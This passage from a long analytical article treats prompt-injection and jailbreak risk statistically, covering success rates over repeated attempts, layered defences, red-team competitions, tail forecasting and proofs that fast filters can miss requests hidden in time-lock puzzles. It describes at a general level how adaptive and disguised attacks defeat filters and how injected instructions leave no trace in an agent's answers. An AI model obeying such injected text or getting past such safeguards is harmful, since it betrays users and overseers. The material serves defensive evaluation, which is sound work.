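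This is good evidence for the models Biroli tested, but it doesn't settle the matter for the experiments by Halder and colleagues. Any finite collection of breakable requests has a hardest one, so its curve must eventually turn exponential whichever explanation is right. It's still unclear whether a larger collection would keep adding harder requests. Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with attacks that a program had improved step by step, and Biroli's theory doesn't cover attacks of that kind. He also tested only open models of three to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. His automated judges were often wrong, too. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they agreed with only 14% of the successes reported by his main judge and 79% of those reported by a stricter one. The fitted numbers changed with the judge, though his formula still forecast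 well.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that no single Beta distribution fitted its results. Attacks succeeded nearly every time on some targets, rarely on many others, and never in 100 attempts on a large share. The paper therefore added a group of targets with p exactly zero. If such targets exist, the curve levels off, because some targets stay safe however many attempts the attacker makes. But a target with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so 100 attempts are too few to distinguish an unbreakable target from one that would be broken after a few thousand.

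The dispute affects how far the company with the email assistant can extrapolate from a test result. A curve measured on a few hundred scenarios may turn steeply upwards near the end only because the testers ran out of hard scenarios. All of these studies also assume that attackers don't improve their methods over repeated attempts.

### What developers report for one attempt and for many

Some developers publish such rates in system cards, which describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 covers separate tests of prompt injection by adaptive attackers for coding, computer use (in which the model operates a computer through its screen) and browser use. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc's guide for teams that build agents, reports the card's success rates for attacks on computer use with all safeguards on as 8% after one attempt and 50%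 after an unlimited number. The limit was more likely 200 attempts, the number Anthropic used for similar models. The guide gives a rate of 0% for coding.

VentureBeat reports an even wider gap between settings for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same month. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. In computer use without safeguards, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

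manveerc puts the zero in coding down to the structure of code and program output, in which hidden instructions are easier to detect. That may be part of the reason, but code also contains comments and documentation in ordinary language, and the published rates don't isolate the cause. He goes on to calculate that an agent doing 50 tasks a day with an 8% failure rate would be compromised about four times a day. This holds only if an attacker has planted an injection in every task, whereas most of the email company's mail would come from people with no such intention.

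According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026 and quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives more recent rates. After 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another developer) and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

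The last column of the next table shows the chance of at least one success in N attempts, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ from the success rate p for one attempt, as if every target were equally weak.

| Model and setting | Source | One attempt | Many attempts | Calculated for equal targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
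| Claude Sonnet 4.6, computer use, all safeguards | manveerc | 8% | 50%, probably after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt injection benchmark | Schneier on Security | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The measured rates are all well below the calculated ones. An attacker who learned from failures would succeed more often than calculated, so learning can't explain the gap. The likely reason is that some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail almost immediately. This offers a company little reassurance unless it knows which kind of target its assistant is.

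These figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. A fairer comparison is with Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series. Its 15-attempt rate on the same benchmark was 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own software, no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, though that is too few to rule out a rate of 1% or 2%. Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. The comparisons with other companies' models deserve some caution, because Anthropic chose which results to publish and its own model ranked first. According to Schneier on Security, developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but prevention is impossible in general.

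Few developers publish enough to draw such a curve. When VentureBeat compared documents from four developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate rose with repeated attempts. Anthropic gave rates after one, ten and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after one and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks on one type of connection, Meta used a public set of 97 agent tasks, and Google published no test of prompt injection.

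### Several layers of defence

Since no single defence is reliable enough, developers combine them. Suppose the email company has three layers: a filter on incoming mail, the model's own training, and a filter on outgoing replies. Suppose also that each layer lets through 10% of attacks (all figures here are invented). If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through all three.

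The correct calculation in every case is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed).

Independence means that the conditional probabilities are still 10%. They will be higher if an attack that fools one layer is likely to fool the next. Now suppose that 2% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers, such as a language that none of them handles well. Those attacks always get through, so the combined rate can't fall below 2%. For each layer still to let through 10% overall, it must let through about 8.2% of the other attacks. The combined rate is then

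0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%,

about twenty times the rate under independence. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 2.00%. An attacker would need 34 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 693.

Even 2% is too low if the attacker adapts. It is the share of attacks that happen to exploit the weakness all three layers have in common, and an attacker who discovers that weakness will use only attacks that exploit it. From then on every attack gets through, and the three layers protect the company no better than one would.

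Layers built from language models may fail together for less obvious reasons than the tampered interface at Bybit, such as similar training data or a shared tendency to follow text written in an authoritative style. manveerc describes his five recommended layers as independent, but he concedes that when a second model reviews the first one's actions, both have the same architectural weaknesses. He also recommends controls that work differently, such as letting an email agent write drafts but not send them. The agent would then be unable to send an email even if a message confused every model in the chain.

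Measurements of real systems usually show how much protection a layer adds, but not why the remaining attacks succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment, and measured the share of individual attempts that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, this rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Across Opus 4.5 and three other models, the rate with the improved safeguards was between 14% and 20% of the rate for the model alone.

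Reducing the success rate per attempt can have less effect after many attempts. If safeguards divide the chance that an attempt succeeds by six for every target, an attacker can roughly restore the old result by making six times as many attempts. In the computer-use tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards doubled the share of targets that withstood 200 attempts, from 21.4% to 42.9%, but attacks still succeeded against 57.1% of targets, down from 78.6%.

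Extra layers also block legitimate requests, and these errors add up in the same way. Three filters that each wrongly stop 1% of legitimate mail will together stop nearly 3% of it if their errors are independent. Anthropic found a similar trade-off within a single model. In tests on coding requests related to computer security, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

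Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers meant to block jailbreaks. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to turn it into training examples for two classifiers. One checked users' prompts, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it. In a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate per attempt from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so the 4.4% doesn't measure success against an attacker who adapts to the defense.

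A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version that uses less compute. It examines each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A small classifier screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic reported that the new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. On a hypothetical service with a million honest requests a day, it would wrongly block about 500 of them, whereas the earlier system would have added 3,800 refusals.

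The two-stage design saves money, but the expensive classifier checks only what the screening classifier flags, so it adds no protection against attacks that the screening classifier passes as harmless. An operator can lower that risk by setting the screening classifier to flag inputs more readily, because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check.

### How sharing makes a rare success repeatable

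As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each try to attack the same model 100 times, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each person has about a 1% chance of succeeding. Together they make 100,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one person succeeds is over 99.99%. If that person publishes the message that worked, the others no longer need to search for one.

They may not succeed every time, because a model's answers vary at random even when the input stays the same. Hughes and colleagues found that when they reused a message that had worked once, it worked again about 20% of the time. At that rate, each of the 1,000 people would have an 89% chance of success within ten attempts, compared with 0.1% if they had made ten attempts of their own. The 20% came from one kind of attack on models from 2024, and the rate will differ for other attacks and models. A universal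 jailbreak would be more useful to its finders than such a message, because it would work for a wide range of forbidden tasks.

For this reason, an average rate measured on fresh attempts is a poor guide to the risk after a technique becomes public. Such a technique also makes failures happen together. Suppose 100,000 companies use the same email assistant, and each has a 0.1% chance of a successful attack in a given year. If their failures were independent, about 100 companies would suffer one every year, and the number would rarely be below 80 or above 120. If instead all the failures came from a single technique that defeated every copy at once, and that technique had a 0.1% chance of appearing in any year, the average would still be 100 a year. But most years would have no successful attacks, and in the year the technique appeared, all 100,000 companies would be exposed at the same time.

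When someone publishes an attack technique, the developer also learns what to fix. The damage depends on how many people use the technique before the developer blocks it, and on whether the fix also stops slight variations of it. If attackers share the technique only among themselves, they gain the same advantage, and the developer may not learn of it until after the harm is done.

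## What testing can show about rare failures

The calculations so far assumed that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is known. In practice a developer has to estimate p from tests, and a good defence makes this harder because most test attacks fail. Suppose the company with the email assistant sends it 300 hostile messages and none of them works. If the tests were independent and representative of future messages, this result makes large values of p implausible, though p could still be above zero.

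By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't reject is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n clean tests is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The company's 300 clean messages give a bound of 1%. If the true rate were 1%, 300 tests in a row would be clean only about one time in twenty.

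A bound of 1% still allows 100 successful attacks a year if the company receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, as in the earlier illustration. To lower the bound to one success a year, the company would need 30,000 tests with no successful attack. A bound of 10⁻⁹ would require about three billion such tests, or 95 years of testing at one test a second. If one attack succeeds in n tests, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

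The tests must also be independent. In the study of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% per attempt. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If attacks nearly always succeed in some scenarios and never succeed in the others, repeating a scenario adds little information, and it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. The upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is then 3/72, or about 4%.

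### The limit for critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before language models existed. Aviation authorities commonly require that a catastrophic system failure occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

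Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the limit. The first is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its faults, but this also needs far too much testing to support a figure this small. The second is to have separate teams write versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence by experiment requires observing the rare joint failures. The email company has the same problem if it multiplies the failure rates of three filters.

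Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a system should believe after watching it run without failure. If every value of p is equally plausible beforehand, the chance that n clean tests will be followed by another n clean tests is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

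or just over one half. After 300 clean messages, the email company should therefore expect roughly even odds that the next 300 will also be clean. To claim much more, it would need strong reasons to trust the assistant before the tests began. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources of confidence, such as experience with similar systems and the quality of the development process, and judged that these could strengthen a claim somewhat but couldn't carry it to one in a billion.

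### When attackers choose the inputs

These limits apply even without an attacker. An attacker also makes the tests unrepresentative of the messages the system receives. Suppose the email assistant obeys messages written in one unusual style, which accounts for one in a million of the messages the testers sample from. Three hundred random tests will almost certainly miss it. The 1% bound will be correct for that pool of messages, but an attacker who discovers the style will use it every time, and nearly every message will succeed.

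*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this gap can be by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences reworded the model's instructions, trained the model on examples of attacks, added a filter, or relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. The researchers followed each defence's original evaluation where they could and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They used three automated methods, which proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked eight of the defences.

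Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that reinforce the user's instructions, fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. For a model that its developers had trained to resist injections, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter failed 71% of the time. These rates are the share of targets that an attack eventually broke. One automated method, for example, ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each target.

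The results don't predict how often a commercial product would fail in use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and in the tests of filters they gave the attacking program access to the filter's confidence, which an outsider might not have. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the low success rates of fixed attacks were almost useless for predicting the rates of adaptive ones. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against one defence with a hidden check, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% with full information.

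Automated testing can also miss attacks that people find. In a selected group of scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program broke 69%, while the people together broke all of them. A developer's automated tests may therefore find nothing because the search program is too weak, even when people could break the defence.

### Public competitions

One response is to invite as many skilled people as possible to attack. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this on a large scale in March and April 2025. Entrants competed for $171,800 by trying to make agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). The agents had simulated tools, and the organisers hid which model ran each agent. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and entrants could appeal to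 human experts.

Gray Swan held another competition late in 2025, restricted to attacks that hide instructions in outside material such as emails, web pages and code. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

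| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The models, tasks and definitions of success behind the similar rates in the last row all differed, so those rates don't show that security stayed the same. In the spring competition, entrants broke every model repeatedly. Hidden instructions in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Those rates are higher than the 3.4% because they count sessions, not single attempts.

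In the later competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Opus 4.5's low rate, entrants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, over about 12,000 attempts.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the entrants had been running out of weaknesses, this growth should have slowed. But the steady growth doesn't mean that they kept finding new weaknesses at a steady pace, because many successes were near copies of one another. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

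Successful attacks often carried over between models. After the spring competition, the organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which hadn't taken part. A single attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. Related models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Because these attacks had already worked, the rates measure how well attackers can reuse known attacks, and new attacks would succeed less often.

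In the later competition, attacks carried over mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks that broke weaker ones can therefore expect them to fail whether or not the model is secure. Public collections of known attacks have the same problem if the attacks come mainly from older models.

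Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message, because entrants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates aren't an upper bound for an attacker with more skill or patience than the average entrant, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran further rounds through August 2026 and has since started a three-week contest against agents in the software that customers use.

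### Forecasting beyond the sample

Besides counting successful attacks, developers can measure how close a model came to answering a request it refused. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

First, they gave each test query a score, based on the probability p that the model would respond to it with a particular bad output. They didn't need to wait for the output to appear. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a harmful answer gives the chance of that exact answer, even if it is one in a trillion. They converted p to a score

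ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads very small probabilities over a convenient scale.

Next, they took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line to them. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The line is

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a negative slope a, because higher scores are rarer. The assumption behind it comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues gave reasons to expect the one that produces this line.

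Finally, they extended the line. The highest score among n queries should be close to the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S(ψ) equal to 1/n, solved for ψ, and converted the result back to a probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer scores 1,000 queries. One in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. All 1,000 would probably have produced refusals in testing. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. According to the fitted line, it falls to two thirds of its value again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore have an exponent of about 2.7, which is a 0.2% chance of producing the bad answer. That chance should rise to 1.7% for the worst query in 100,000 and about 6.5% for the worst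 in a million.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses must cause most of the average error. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

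The direction of the error also matters for a safety decision. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one query in a whole deployment would produce the bad output. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. This chance could be high even when each query was unlikely to produce the bad output, because many small probabilities added up.

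These results are useful for a method that needs no observed failures, but the conditions were favourable. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. The largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas forecasting from a realistic test to billions of queries would involve a much larger increase. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one exact answer, although a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked them for the essential information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

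### Why the forecasts can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, using messages that its compilers had marked as toxic. The risk score depended on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which the researchers chose because the error was large, a line fitted to the highest scores among 250 prompts underestimated the worst score among 2,050 others by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

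They traced such errors to several causes. Chance variation in the few highest scores makes the forecast noisy and usually a little too high. If the true relationship is a curve, extending a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because the line is then fitted only to ordinary inputs. In their illustration, one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred.

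If the scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small part representing testing and a large part representing deployment. They use the small part to forecast the worst scores in the large one, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

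Training could also make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one run without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers prevented this by blocking adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. With this safeguard, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract the password, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary training to reduce leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than six.

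The evidence is weaker outside the password game. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method did about as well as simply training the agent to perform better, though it did better once the researchers also corrected the forecasts for their average bias. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible divided the squared error by 3.2, which reduces the typical error by less than half. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model larger than eight billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety. A model might, for example, learn to leak the password later in its reply, which the score doesn't measure. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from both the original and trained versions of a model with four billion parameters. The original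 version leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained version in none.

The remedy also requires examples of the rare inputs, or at least of similar ones. An attacker who invents a new technique produces a kind of input that neither part of the training set contained. Tail forecasting can therefore give the email company early warning about kinds of message the company already knows, but it can't bound the risk from new ones.

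### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Forecasting extrapolates from the worst test inputs to a larger deployment, while other research tries to estimate a tiny probability directly. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that a test with n random inputs almost always misses a behaviour whose probability is far below 1/n. The test then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, even though only the first might matter in a large deployment.

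One approach is importance sampling, in which testers draw inputs that are more likely to cause the failure and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the skewed test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose the skewed test makes every failure-causing input 10,000 times more common, and 100 of 10,000 tests fail. The estimated failure rate in ordinary use is then 1% divided by 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no failures in 10,000 tests.

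Importance sampling works only if testers can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such inputs. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach the region that produces the bad output. In one version, they split each record into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned about 65,000 runs of the model into more than four billion artificial cases. This version assumes that the two parts vary independently.

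Wu and Hilton checked the estimates by running the models on more than four billion random inputs and selecting outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But the models had at most four layers, the failure was the appearance of one particular token, and the researchers specified the distribution of inputs exactly. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in four billion runs, so the reference values for the rarest outputs are rough.

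Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because the search had found no input that produced them. An older method, which recombines internal activity, avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method was often more accurate on the same small models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the older method, but one who must investigate every alarm might not.

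Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended importance sampling to somewhat larger models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They estimated how often a model would fail by chance when given the same prompt repeatedly. Their method alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, samples answers from the copy, and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them. In their most easily checked tests, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to alter the copy. On the smaller model, estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event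 Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unaltered model and concentrate on partly written answers that its internal activity suggests are heading towards a failure.

These methods reduce the billions of tests that the rule of three requires, because they use information that a simple count of passes and failures ignores. They are well suited to estimating, for example, how often an agent will delete a database while doing a routine task. For attacks, they can estimate how often a given message works, but not how often attackers will send such a message or whether someone will write a better one, because nobody can specify the distribution of messages that future attackers will choose.

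### Whether observation can confirm security

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, described this difficulty in general terms in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because an attack that nobody has tried may still work. Herley argued that observation also can't refute a claim that a precaution is necessary for security, because a system that has stayed unbroken without the precaution may still be broken later. Precautions therefore accumulate, since a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one.

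Successful attacks showed that the 12 defences were insecure despite their clean test results, which fits the first part of his argument. Nasr and colleagues accept the same limit on their own methods, writing that a test can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

Successful attacks on language models can be a little hard to interpret, because judges can miscount them and an attack that worked once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half worked again, but many did not. A single genuine success still refutes the claim that a model can't be broken, but not the claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time.

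Herley's argument is much weaker against claims about rates. A large enough test can support or refute the claim that fewer than 1% of attempts by people like these entrants succeed, because testers can sample that population. No finite test can confirm that an assistant is secure, because that claim covers every possible attack. Rates can also give the email company a reason to drop its third filter, if tests show that attackers who adapt to each setup succeed about as often with the filter as without it. Herley's objection applies again if the company treats a measured rate as true of all attackers.

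Failed attacks can therefore add evidence that a system is secure without proving it, and some add more than others. By the rule of three, the 6,000 failed attempts on Irarrázaval's assistant put an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, but only for people like the 2,000 who took part, who made three attempts each on average. Failures by a few experts who knew the design, had weeks to work and would earn a large prize for success would be better evidence about a serious attacker, even though the rule of three wouldn't apply because their attempts would be neither random nor independent. Cryptographers rely on this kind of evidence when they trust that a problem is hard because specialists have failed to solve it for decades.

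The effort needed to find a first successful attack is also informative. If skilled testers broke last year's assistant in an hour and need three weeks to break this year's, the company learns that the new one is harder for them to break, which it could not have learned from standard tests with a success rate of zero in both years. This measures only the effort the best available testers needed, and a better method could suddenly reduce it, so the company would have to repeat the measurement as methods improve.

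An assistant in public use faces real attackers, but the company can count only the attacks it notices. The late 2025 competition produced thousands of attacks that left no trace in the agent's final answer, so an absence of user complaints is poor evidence that no attacks succeeded. The company would need to check the assistant's recorded actions, such as which messages it sent and to whom, before concluding that a year had passed without a successful attack.

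## What can be proved: limits on filters and guarantees by design

Testing can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried, but a proof can cover every possible input. Some proofs about language models show that a kind of defence must fail, and others show that a design prevents a particular kind of harm.

A proof that a defence fails could show that a successful attack exists, that an attacker can find one easily, or that attacks succeed often. Only the first is true of a cryptocurrency wallet. Every wallet has a private key that opens it, but nobody can find the key easily, and a guess has a negligible chance of succeeding. We could therefore infer little about the expected harm from a proof that some message would defeat the company's email assistant.

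### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter that checks prompts has to read every request, so developers usually make it smaller and faster than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a good filter of this kind does not always exist, provided that time-lock puzzles do.

A time-lock puzzle seals a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The sender can seal it quickly, and anyone can open it, but only by doing a long series of steps one after another, so extra computers don't help. The original version, from 1996, assumes that a repeated calculation with very large numbers has no shortcut without a secret. As with wallet keys, nobody has proved this assumption. A large quantum computer would break the original version, but cryptographers have since built others that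 may resist one.

The gap in computing power matters because a puzzle can take more steps than the filter can run but fewer than the model can. The model can then read a request hidden in the puzzle, while the filter can't. The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such source, there is a model and a second source that produces harmful prompts about as quickly, and no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

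A useful filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through. If it can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, it must let through almost the same share of both, so a filter that passes 99.9% of innocent prompts would pass about 99.9% of harmful ones.

All three claims therefore hold for the model in the proof: attacks exist, they are easy to produce, and they nearly always work. But Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. It searches each prompt for a sealed message, opens it and follows the instructions inside. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model does this, so it doesn't prove any of the three claims for commercial models. It does prove that no general method of building fast external filters works for every model. A developer who says that a filter is secure therefore has to rely on facts about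 the particular model it protects.

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) thus overstates the theorem. The article also describes an experiment by Jaiden Fairoze and others, who were inspired by the proof but used no serious cryptography. They disguised forbidden requests so that the models could decode them but the filters couldn't, and got answers from models including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. This is direct evidence that simple attacks of this type worked on those products in 2025, though the article gives no success rate.

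The theorem covers only filters that are less powerful than the model and treat it as a closed box. A filter that reads the model's internal activity might do better. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who trusted a filter as powerful as the model would still need the untrusted model. They also proved related results for models that cooperate with an attacker through a cryptographic key. Even a filter more powerful than the model fails in that case, which would matter if someone had sabotaged the model.

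They also considered filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there is another model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can pick out the harmful answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result applies only where the harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They note that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a safety classifier that looks for drug recipes in plain language, or the email company's check for passwords in outgoing mail.

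### The argument from incompleteness

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) reaches a broader conclusion from a different part of mathematics. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026 after peer review. He builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements can't be proved within any consistent set of mathematical rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and that a program could list.

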